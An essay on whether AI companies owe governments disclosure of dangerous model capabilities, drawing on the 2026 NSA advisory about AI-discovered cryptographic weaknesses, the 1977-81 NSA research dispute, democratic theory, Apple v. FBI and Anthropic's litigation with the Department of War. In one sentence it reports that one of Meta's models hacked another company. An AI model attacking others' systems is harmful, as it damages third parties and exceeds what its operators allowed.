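On December 2, the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and that together with quantum computing these presented "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true of a weakness that nobody can exploit yet. But neither announcement named a company or an algorithm, so readers could not tell how worried to be.

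Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster transition. A mathematical cryptographer interviewed for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to reporting collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

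Outsiders tried to work out what the secret finding was. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods not approved for national security systems, including some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the finding might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers may use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security, however impractical. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his firm had received a briefing and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought everyone was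 reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, gathered these remarks and warned that they might or might not draw on inside knowledge.

Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. By Saturday, December 5, the administration and the labs were trying to calm people down. "The world is not ending," a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026). In a joint statement that day, the labs confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their discoveries and repeated that there was no immediate threat to the public. They also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, while federal agencies have until at least 2030. The new date is perhaps the best public evidence of how seriously the labs take their findings, because companies do not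 usually bring forward an expensive project by years for a theoretical problem.

### What unnamed sources add

Neither the labs nor the NSA has publicly described what the agency asked for in return. Anonymous sources described it to several news outlets, whose reports *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) sets out in order. The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

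Reuters went further on December 6, citing two people familiar with the matter. Its report, carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking finding.
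- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The labs have confirmed something close to the last of these proposals, announcing stronger safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention clearances or a first look. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intended its proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The legal basis for a clearance rule is also unclear, since officials cannot ordinarily classify a private lab's own findings. An arrangement for a small team to work closely with the NSA might change that by giving the government control of the results.

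The reports differ on whether all the labs paused their research. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work stopped in November, while one source dated Anthropic's halt to October. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The labs' statement doesn't mention a pause. It describes their testing of models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research.

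These accounts may be compatible. A lab could stop searching for new attacks and still check, before a release, whether a model can find them. It could also have stopped most of its work and kept a small team going. Several outlets support the broad claim that the NSA asked for a pause, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has publicly defended the government's right to make such decisions. The claim that all three labs fully complied comes from Reuters' two sources, and the October date comes from one of them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions.

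VandeHei's claim that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models is harder to assess because he does not identify the models or his sources, or say whether encryption was the reason. If he is right, refusing a pause was riskier for the labs than the word "asked" suggests.

### What the labs shared and what they kept

The labs told the government that the capability existed, which was the most important thing not to conceal. They appear to have shared much of the evidence too, because the agencies wrote that they had assessed the threat in consultation with the companies, and officials could hardly have judged whether an attack was practical just from being told that one existed.

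It is much less clear whether the labs gave the NSA the methods. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish how they made them, but they have not said whether the NSA has a full description or can run the unreleased models itself. NSA mathematicians could use a written proof to check one attack, and could use the models to look for others.

The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and no one has explained what it may do with the weaknesses reported to it. The labs could have asked for a restriction, such as a promise to use the findings only for defence, but neither they nor the NSA has mentioned one. The agency may also have known of the weaknesses for years. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether it had.

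The remaining kind of withholding is choosing not to test. This case is unusual because the government reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop looking after they had tested and reported. If they paused completely, neither the labs nor the government would know what the next model could do to encryption, except for whatever the NSA could discover on its own.

The public was told far less. Neither the labs nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them outright, as Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The labs consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so their silence was at least partly a joint decision. According to VandeHei, though, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

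There is a good case for keeping the methods secret, since a bank can install post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack on its old system works. Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to defend, because a company with thousands of systems has to decide which to replace first. Soghoian, a critic of the NSA's approach, expects a rushed migration to cost more and break more than a planned one. But publishing the names would show foreign researchers where to look.

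Some outsiders know more than the public. Cloudflare received its briefing, and Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have agreed to keep them secret and risk losing access if they talk. VandeHei reports that the labs told CAISI, which is part of NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards. But NIST's statement of December 3 discusses only research "reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the published lattice papers. If so, it is unclear how much the people who write the standards know about the flaws in them.

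### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA has tried to restrain private cryptography research before. In the mid-1970s academics began to publish serious work in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. Many of them already distrusted the agency over its part in designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its cryptography conferences and papers might break the law on arms exports. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA. Journalists soon found out, and the agency said he had written on his own initiative.

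The letter worked for a few months. While its lawyers considered the risk, MIT delayed mailing a paper describing RSA to the thousands of people who had requested it. At a conference that October, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented work by two of his students himself, because the university's lawyers thought he would be easier to defend than the students. MIT sent out the paper in December. The following May, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

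By then the government had begun using the Invention Secrecy Act. In April 1978 George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received the secrecy order on his encryption device. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. A group of private inventors in Seattle received an order for a voice scrambler at about the same time, and it lasted until October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, accepted that the Davida order had been a mistake, but he kept arguing that open research could damage national security and that the agency needed some legal power over it.

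Inman got a voluntary scheme instead. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of academics that included Davida and Hellman. In February 1981 the group recommended that researchers send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or deletions, and an author who objected could take the matter to an advisory committee. The president's science adviser would choose most of the committee's members. Authors and journals could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would discourage research.

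The scheme gave the NSA an early look at some papers and spared both sides a court battle. It did little to slow the field, since the agency rarely asked for changes and researchers could ignore its requests, and the practice faded over the following decade. Companies were easier to persuade than professors. In 1989 Xerox agreed to the NSA's request not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

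The 1981 scheme applied to finished papers, but the requests reported in 2026 would affect research at an earlier stage. A pause would prevent the work from being done at all. A first look resembles the 1981 review, but it could cover findings that a company never meant to publish, and it is unclear whether a company could decline. The 1981 scheme also had published terms, a way to object and a printed dissent. The current proposals have none of these, and they are addressed to companies that need the government's goodwill to release their products.

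Clearances would go further by restricting who may do the research. The government normally grants them only to US citizens, which could exclude cryptographers such as Adi Shamir, an Israeli who co-invented RSA. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or reserve the work for Americans, and some cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them. One of the sources complained that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

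The NSA has a stronger argument than it had in 1977. Academics then were mostly inventing stronger encryption, which the agency feared foreign governments would use. Anthropic and OpenAI have found ways to weaken encryption that nearly everyone already uses and that will stay in place for years.

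## The case for telling the government everything

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is entitled to direct what AI companies do about encryption. On a podcast posted on December 6, he said that decisions about the order of events, the checking of new algorithms and "who sees what, when" were ones the government "correctly has decided they get to make" (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). He expects officials to set the plan and the rules of engagement. But he called encryption a bit of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

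The full position, which goes beyond encryption, is that the lab with the pathogen should, without waiting to be asked, tell its government what the model can do, hand over the test results and designs, and let officials use the model. Few people defend all of this, but many defend large parts of it, arguing that voters should control such decisions, that only a state can protect everyone, or that a state will not tolerate the alternative. A developer could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

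### Voters can remove a government

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked on X in early 2026 whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the American military. He was writing about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes Luckey at length and agrees with him, objecting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "not elected and not accountable to the public".

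Luckey and Thompson were discussing what the state may do with a model. Their argument is arguably stronger when applied to what the state may know, since officials who know about a capability can at least argue with the company about its use. For disclosure, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a danger threatens the whole population, people whom the population can remove from office should decide what to do about it.
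2. They cannot decide anything about a danger they have not heard of.
3. Voters can remove a government, but not the management of a company.
4. So a company that hides a dangerous capability is making a decision for everyone that it has no right to make.

The case for disclosure is simpler if it relies on the power to remove a government and leaves consent out. Some people object that nobody agreed to let an AI company rule them, but hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to let the state rule them either. John Locke thought that people consent tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its benefits. David Hume compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship and obeys the captain only because the alternative is a stormy sea. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often make binding agreements to avoid something terrible, so Hume's reply may not be decisive.

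In *The authority of democracy* (2004) and a later book, *The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano explains why an equal vote should carry so much weight. People disagree about justice, and their opinions tend to favour their own interests, yet they have to live under one set of laws. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) argues that a society should settle these disagreements in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals, which Christiano calls public equality. For law and policy, this means giving everyone an equal say. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) explains that citizens then have a duty to obey even a mistaken decision, because the procedure that produced it was fair. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff) describes a more cautious version, in which the duty covers at least some democratic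 laws.

Christiano wrote that if he defied a democratic law, he would in effect be treating himself "like a god or the others like children". An executive who decides that elected officials are too reckless to hear about a pathogen fits this description fairly well. The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes the line in order to dispute it in *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post extracted from his book *Against Democracy*. He objects to arguments that rely on what disobedience expresses about other people. A developer might add that it understands its model better than voters do, and that there is nothing insulting about saying so. This is true of what the model can do, but the right response for the country depends on how people weigh safety against freedom and cost, and developers have no special expertise in that.

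A bigger difficulty is that Christiano defends a duty to obey laws, and no federal law orders American developers to report most capabilities, so a company that says nothing about them is not defying anyone. John Rawls offers a way around this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions, whether or not they have promised to. The duty also includes helping to establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this requires little sacrifice.

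Supporting a legislature can require more than obeying it. Congress cannot sensibly decide whether to regulate AI in biology if only the developers know how dangerous their models are and they keep this to themselves. It may have passed no reporting law because it does not know what developers are withholding. So on Rawls's view, the lack of a law does not excuse a developer for staying silent. But his condition about cost matters here, because a developer loses little by giving a warning, whereas it could lose much of its business if it handed over a model's weights and they leaked. Rawls's view therefore supports reporting a capability more firmly than it supports handing over everything.

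Another philosopher, A. John Simmons, doubts that a duty to promote justice gives any particular state a right to obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with Amnesty International. Amnesty cannot demand dues from someone who never joined, even if paying them would clearly advance human rights. That person is free to do good in some other way. The pathogen lab could similarly claim that it serves public safety by warning vaccine makers and the firms that screen DNA orders.

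Simmons's critics reply that a state is unlike a charity because it sets the rules everyone else relies on, and people cannot treat each other justly if each follows a private set of rules. This argument is stronger for property law than for a warning about a virus, since a lab that phones a vaccine maker does not undermine anyone's rules. But a lab that tells five firms and leaves out the government is making public policy, even if it has good intentions, because it has chosen who gets protection first and what everyone else may know.

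The best objection to the democratic argument is that, even if all of its premises are true, a secret report does not satisfy them. The person who receives the report is usually an unelected official in an agency such as the NSA. The agency answers to the president, but the executive is only one part of the government and is not the whole people. Voters, whose authority is supposed to justify the report, also cannot punish a misuse that they never hear about. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* defends the view that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name", which makes the public responsible for the rules those officials make. It is hard to see how the public could be responsible for what an agency does with a report that it keeps secret from them.

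The objection applies to the Pentagon dispute. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, remarked that Congress was absent from it. He was defending Thompson, whom another journalist had accused of making a case for fascism. Gruber thought Thompson was arguing against rule by corporations. Similarly, Altman says the government has decided that these decisions belong to it, but Congress has passed no law to that effect.

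Defenders of disclosure can answer that the company's silence is worse. Once an agency has a report, a congressional committee can demand it, an inspector general can investigate, and the next administration will find it in the files. If only the company knows, these checks are much less likely. This is a good answer to a developer that wants to tell nobody. It also gives the developer a reason to make sure Congress can find out, since an agency gets its democratic authority from the people who oversee it.

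### Only a state can warn everyone

The argument from defence, which requires no theory of authority, is that a dangerous capability threatens people who do not know about it and whom the developer cannot reach. Someone has to warn them, get them to act together, and judge whether an enemy is close to the same discovery, all of which a state can do and a company cannot. Since delay gives attackers time to catch up, the developer should tell the state early and in enough detail for officials to act.

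The encryption case supports much of this. The NSA could order the operators of classified networks to replace their encryption, which OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have done. The agency's warning of December 2 also reached far beyond those networks. The next day, Kitson reports, Google cited "increased urgency" and said it would stop recognising certificates based on the elliptic curve P-256 from mid-March. The Jerusalem Post reports that the software community Mozilla also sped up its move to newer encryption.

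Officials can also compare a discovery with secret intelligence. Suppose the pathogen lab's designs resemble a virus that a foreign military institute seems to be working on. An analyst who knew about both would recognize an emergency that the lab, seeing only a worrying test result, would miss. The Australian mousepox researchers, like the lab, had no secret intelligence to compare with their result.

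Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants the government to start preparing for a model before it is finished. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, proposes that labs give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and send engineers to help officials find and patch flaws in critical systems. This could give officials much more time than the June executive order, which asks for up to 30 days with a covered model before other partners receive it. Zuckerberg wants the checkpoints to be available for government "use and review", and thinks the government might need a temporary advantage in using the most advanced systems. If he means that labs should hand over the weights, this would be a very full disclosure.

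Zuckerberg proposes early access as a way to make the country safer without holding up a launch, not out of deference to the state. He thinks that even a two-month lead in AI is extremely valuable and that delaying American releases by a month could help foreign rivals, so he opposes a fixed review timetable. His essay came at an awkward time, days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

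Zuckerberg's support for giving the government early access assumes that the public will get the model soon afterwards. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that too much government power could lead to a totalitarian state, and his remedy is to distribute AI as widely as possible. He would presumably dislike a lab sharing its pathogen model only with officials.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends requiring developers to report at least their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of AI hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Barnett also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. He wants officials to have warning before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a company may be unable to prove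 that it has deleted every copy, because weights are easy to copy and training leaves copies on many machines.

Another thing only a state can do is negotiate with other states. Barnett thinks that the United States and China may eventually want to restrain AI together, and that each would first have to know what its own companies have built. But the minimum list of disclosures he proposes does not include methods or weights. He also acknowledges that it is hard to turn test results into an estimate of risk, so officials who received every score might still not know which ones should worry them.

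The main weakness of the defence argument is that defenders seldom need everything. A company that screens DNA orders needs to know which sequences to look for, but not how the model came up with them. Every additional copy of a dangerous design gives spies another chance to steal it and employees another chance to leak it. Private companies also did some of the defending in December, when Google could change its own certificate rules without anyone's permission.

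Supporters of full disclosure reply that a developer is poorly placed to decide what defenders need. If the pathogen lab sends a two-page summary, it has to guess which details a vaccine team needs. NSA mathematicians given only a description of an attack may miss that it also works against a cipher the developer did not test. The developer may also be tempted to omit anything embarrassing. These are good reasons to let officials ask for more and to give a health agency the designs if it needs them for a vaccine. The case is weaker for sending every design to every agency on the first day, especially to an agency that carries out attacks as well as defending against them.

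### Keeping a weapon from the state

Thompson endorses Luckey's democratic argument but also makes a harsher one of his own. He begins with Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and asks what would follow if it were literally true. Nuclear weapons limit what other countries can do to their owner, and he writes that this is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes that important, a company that makes it and dictates terms to the military is building a power base that could rival the military. Thompson thinks no state would tolerate this, so either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He adds that current models are not yet that powerful and that he does not want Anthropic destroyed.

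In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith also describes the dispute as a struggle between the corporation and the nation-state over who has ultimate power in society. A later Stratechery essay, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, went further in June. Its summary says that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business and even to challenge the government.

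Thompson does not discuss secret capabilities, but concealment would make the problem he describes worse. Officials can estimate the threat a company poses if they know what it has, but if they discover a capability it hid, they have to assume there are others, and they may want to take control of its computers, its weights and perhaps its management. So even a developer that deeply distrusts its government has a reason to tell it everything, because the secret will probably come out eventually and the developer could lose the company as well. Zuckerberg also thinks secrecy is dangerous, and that the worst case for human control over AI is leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

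Thompson's argument gives a company a strong motive to disclose, but it doesn't establish a duty to do so. A shopkeeper may be wise to pay a gang for protection without owing it anything. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority, which a state has if it keeps order and people generally obey it. Thompson's argument requires only de facto authority. A duty to disclose would need another basis, such as Christiano's argument about equality or the lives that a warning might save.

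The prediction is also uncertain, because disclosure can invite control too. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings promptly, and the NSA reportedly responded by asking for a pause and proposing measures that included security clearances. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and doing so could be the most stringent American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. A cynical executive might conclude that the two labs would have kept more freedom by saying nothing.

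Thompson's side can reply that the government treated the labs mildly. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in one field of research, which is far milder than seizing a company. It is hard to judge how much the labs' openness helped, because there is no well-known case of an American lab being caught hiding a capability this dangerous to compare them with.

### Telling and arming

Even if a developer must tell its government about a capability, it does not follow that the developer must help the government use it. A locksmith who warns the police that a popular lock is faulty has not agreed to open people's doors for them. Luckey and Thompson would probably object that if voters have the authority to learn about a weapon through their representatives, they also have the authority to decide how the military uses it, and a company cannot accept the first and reject the second.

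A developer that reports a capability but refuses to build a weapon leaves the decision with the state, which can change the law, offer better terms or hire someone else. Concealing the capability prevents the state from considering the matter at all. The difference is smaller when nobody else can do the work, because refusal can then determine the outcome almost as completely as concealment.

The distinction between informing a government and arming it also becomes thin when the developer hands over the method. Telling officials that a model can design a more transmissible virus warns them, but giving them the designs provides most of what they would need to start making the virus, even if the lab never helps them again. So a developer that tells its government everything cannot be sure that it has not armed the government. The case for full disclosure is therefore strongest for the existence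 of a capability and the evidence for it, and weakest for designs and weights, which are what distinguish full disclosure from more modest positions.

### When the state breaks its own laws

Rawls's duty applies only to institutions that are just, or nearly so, and Christiano also limits democracy's authority, deriving both the authority and its limits from public equality. He holds that when an elected assembly knowingly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, such as the vote or freedom of expression, its decision has no authority. His critic Corey Brettschneider thinks the decision retains some weight, which people should balance against the harm. Christiano answers with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The harm is small compared with the will of a whole legislature, yet the decision is plainly void, which is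 hard to explain if the legislature's vote still carries weight.

Ten stresses that, on this account, a law that violates public equality loses its authority but the assembly's other laws keep theirs. This is quite demanding for a developer, because an executive who is appalled by one government programme cannot use Christiano's theory to justify silence about everything else. A government that uses AI to track its political opponents has no right to the developer's help in tracking them, but it may still have a right to hear about a pathogen.

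The whole argument fails, though, once voters can no longer remove the government in practice. Ten describes how an elected government could control and manipulate what people believe between elections, so that it becomes unlikely to lose even a free vote. Such a government would have little more claim to decide for voters than a company has. A government that ignored court orders or cancelled elections would reach that point faster.

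People disagree about how close the United States is to it. In March 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) published a conversation between the policy analyst Dean Ball and the economist Russ Roberts about eroding constitutional norms. Its introduction raises the possibility that the most powerful AI will arrive just when the republic is least equipped to govern it. Thompson shares some of these worries. He calls the NSA aggressive and creative in its reading of surveillance law, and thought one of the administration's measures against Anthropic went beyond what the law allowed. He wants new laws and stronger oversight, and thinks letting an unelected executive decide would lead to something even more despotic.

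As a state becomes less free, the argument from defence weakens more slowly than the democratic one. Dictators also want working banks and a healthy population, and a lab could save many lives by warning an unelected government's health ministry. The case for doing so depends on whether the ministry will pass on the warning and whether the army will get hold of the designs. Thompson's prediction becomes more plausible as a state becomes less lawful. A government that courts cannot restrain is more likely to seize a company that hides something from it, though it has less right to do so. The lab with the pathogen might still report to such a government out of fear, or to get a vaccine made, but it would no longer owe the report to the government itself.

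## The case for reporting a capability but refusing some uses of it

American doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the health authorities. The American Medical Association tells them not to take part in executions, even lawful ones. Few people see any conflict between the two rules. Reporting protects people who might otherwise catch the disease, and a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution withholds no information the state needs.

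A developer could treat dangerous capabilities in the same way. The lab with the pathogen would tell officials what its model can do and show them the evidence, because people could die if nobody prepares. But it would decide what to help with. It might refuse to hand over the designs or the weights, or to build something new for the government, such as a version of the model trained to design viruses without refusing. Or it might supply the model and forbid certain uses by contract. Elected officials, whose authority is the main argument for telling the government everything, could still act on the warning by any other means.

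### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, used for his county job, but could not get past the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections so the FBI could try every possible passcode. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's digital signature.

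The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it, and whether investigators could manage without the company's help. Apple replied that phone companies already used such recording devices in their own business, whereas Apple would have to assign six to ten people for two to four weeks to make software it thought too dangerous to exist. It also argued that Congress had declined to require this kind of help, and that forcing a company to write code violated its freedom of speech.

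Apple had given the FBI the data it held from Farook's online backups, and its engineers had suggested ways to get more. It refused only to build a tool that police, thieves or foreign governments could use on other phones.

The case ended without a ruling on these objections because the Justice Department withdrew in March, after an outside party showed the FBI a way into the phone. In February, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had sided with Apple in a case about a different iPhone, but his decision did not bind other courts. The courts have therefore not settled whether they can make a company build such a tool. The Justice Department had insisted that the FBI could not get in without Apple. Its inspector general found in 2018 that one FBI unit had begun asking its contractors for help only shortly before the court order, and that one contractor had already developed most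 of a solution.

Apple is only a partial model for AI developers because everyone already knew it could write the software, so it had no discovery to report.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department ten years later was about what the department could do with a product it already used. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

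Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits, because once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not see what users asked it or switch it off.

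In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the department on improving them. He objected to mass surveillance mostly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent the use he feared.

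Anthropic probably knows better than the Pentagon how often Claude makes mistakes, so its refusal on weapons resembles an engineer's refusal to certify a bridge. The company has no such expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should permit, so although it can still decline to do that work, officials have less reason to defer to its judgement.

On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since the department would be treating the company as a danger and its product as essential. He refused the terms and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

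At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that needed it six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on March 4. The same day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The notice was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) told customers that the notice covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

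### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the department on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: the two uses that Anthropic refused, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract permits "all lawful purposes". It forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons on its own where the law or the department's policy requires human control, but that clause alone would not stop a use that both the law and the policy allowed. An amendment on March 2 added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought commercially. The department agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

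OpenAI says that the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they later change, but the wording it published cites a dated version of only one of these, the directive on autonomous weapons. The company relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. If this works as described, the department accepted more practical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had over Claude. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

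### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

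The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. On free speech, the court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

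Lin had been less troubled by similar evidence. One incident the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with its partners to resolve that incident. Amodei had also confirmed that he did not object to the military operation.

The appeals court's reading of the law matters for any developer that wants to refuse a use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority decided that a supplier could be a risk because of what it did, even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the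 department finds unreasonable would count as a risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. For now, the second law allows the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, although Lin has struck down the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

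### Separating a warning from a weapon

A developer can report a capability and refuse some uses of it only if it can warn the government without also giving it the means to attack. How far this is possible depends on the kind of capability.

The people who maintain a piece of software need to know where a flaw is and how to trigger it, but a skilled attacker with the same information can usually work out how to exploit it. Attackers can even find the flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch, though the patch also protects everyone who installs it. It therefore matters who receives the report. The maintainers need the details, while officials mostly need to know how serious the flaw is and which important systems contain it. A security agency that received the details of hundreds of unpatched flaws could use them for attacks, however the developer described the list.

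When a model can find many such flaws, the developer can report that ability separately from the flaws. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview. It briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model. It also gave access to a few operators of critical infrastructure and, according to Just Security, committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems.

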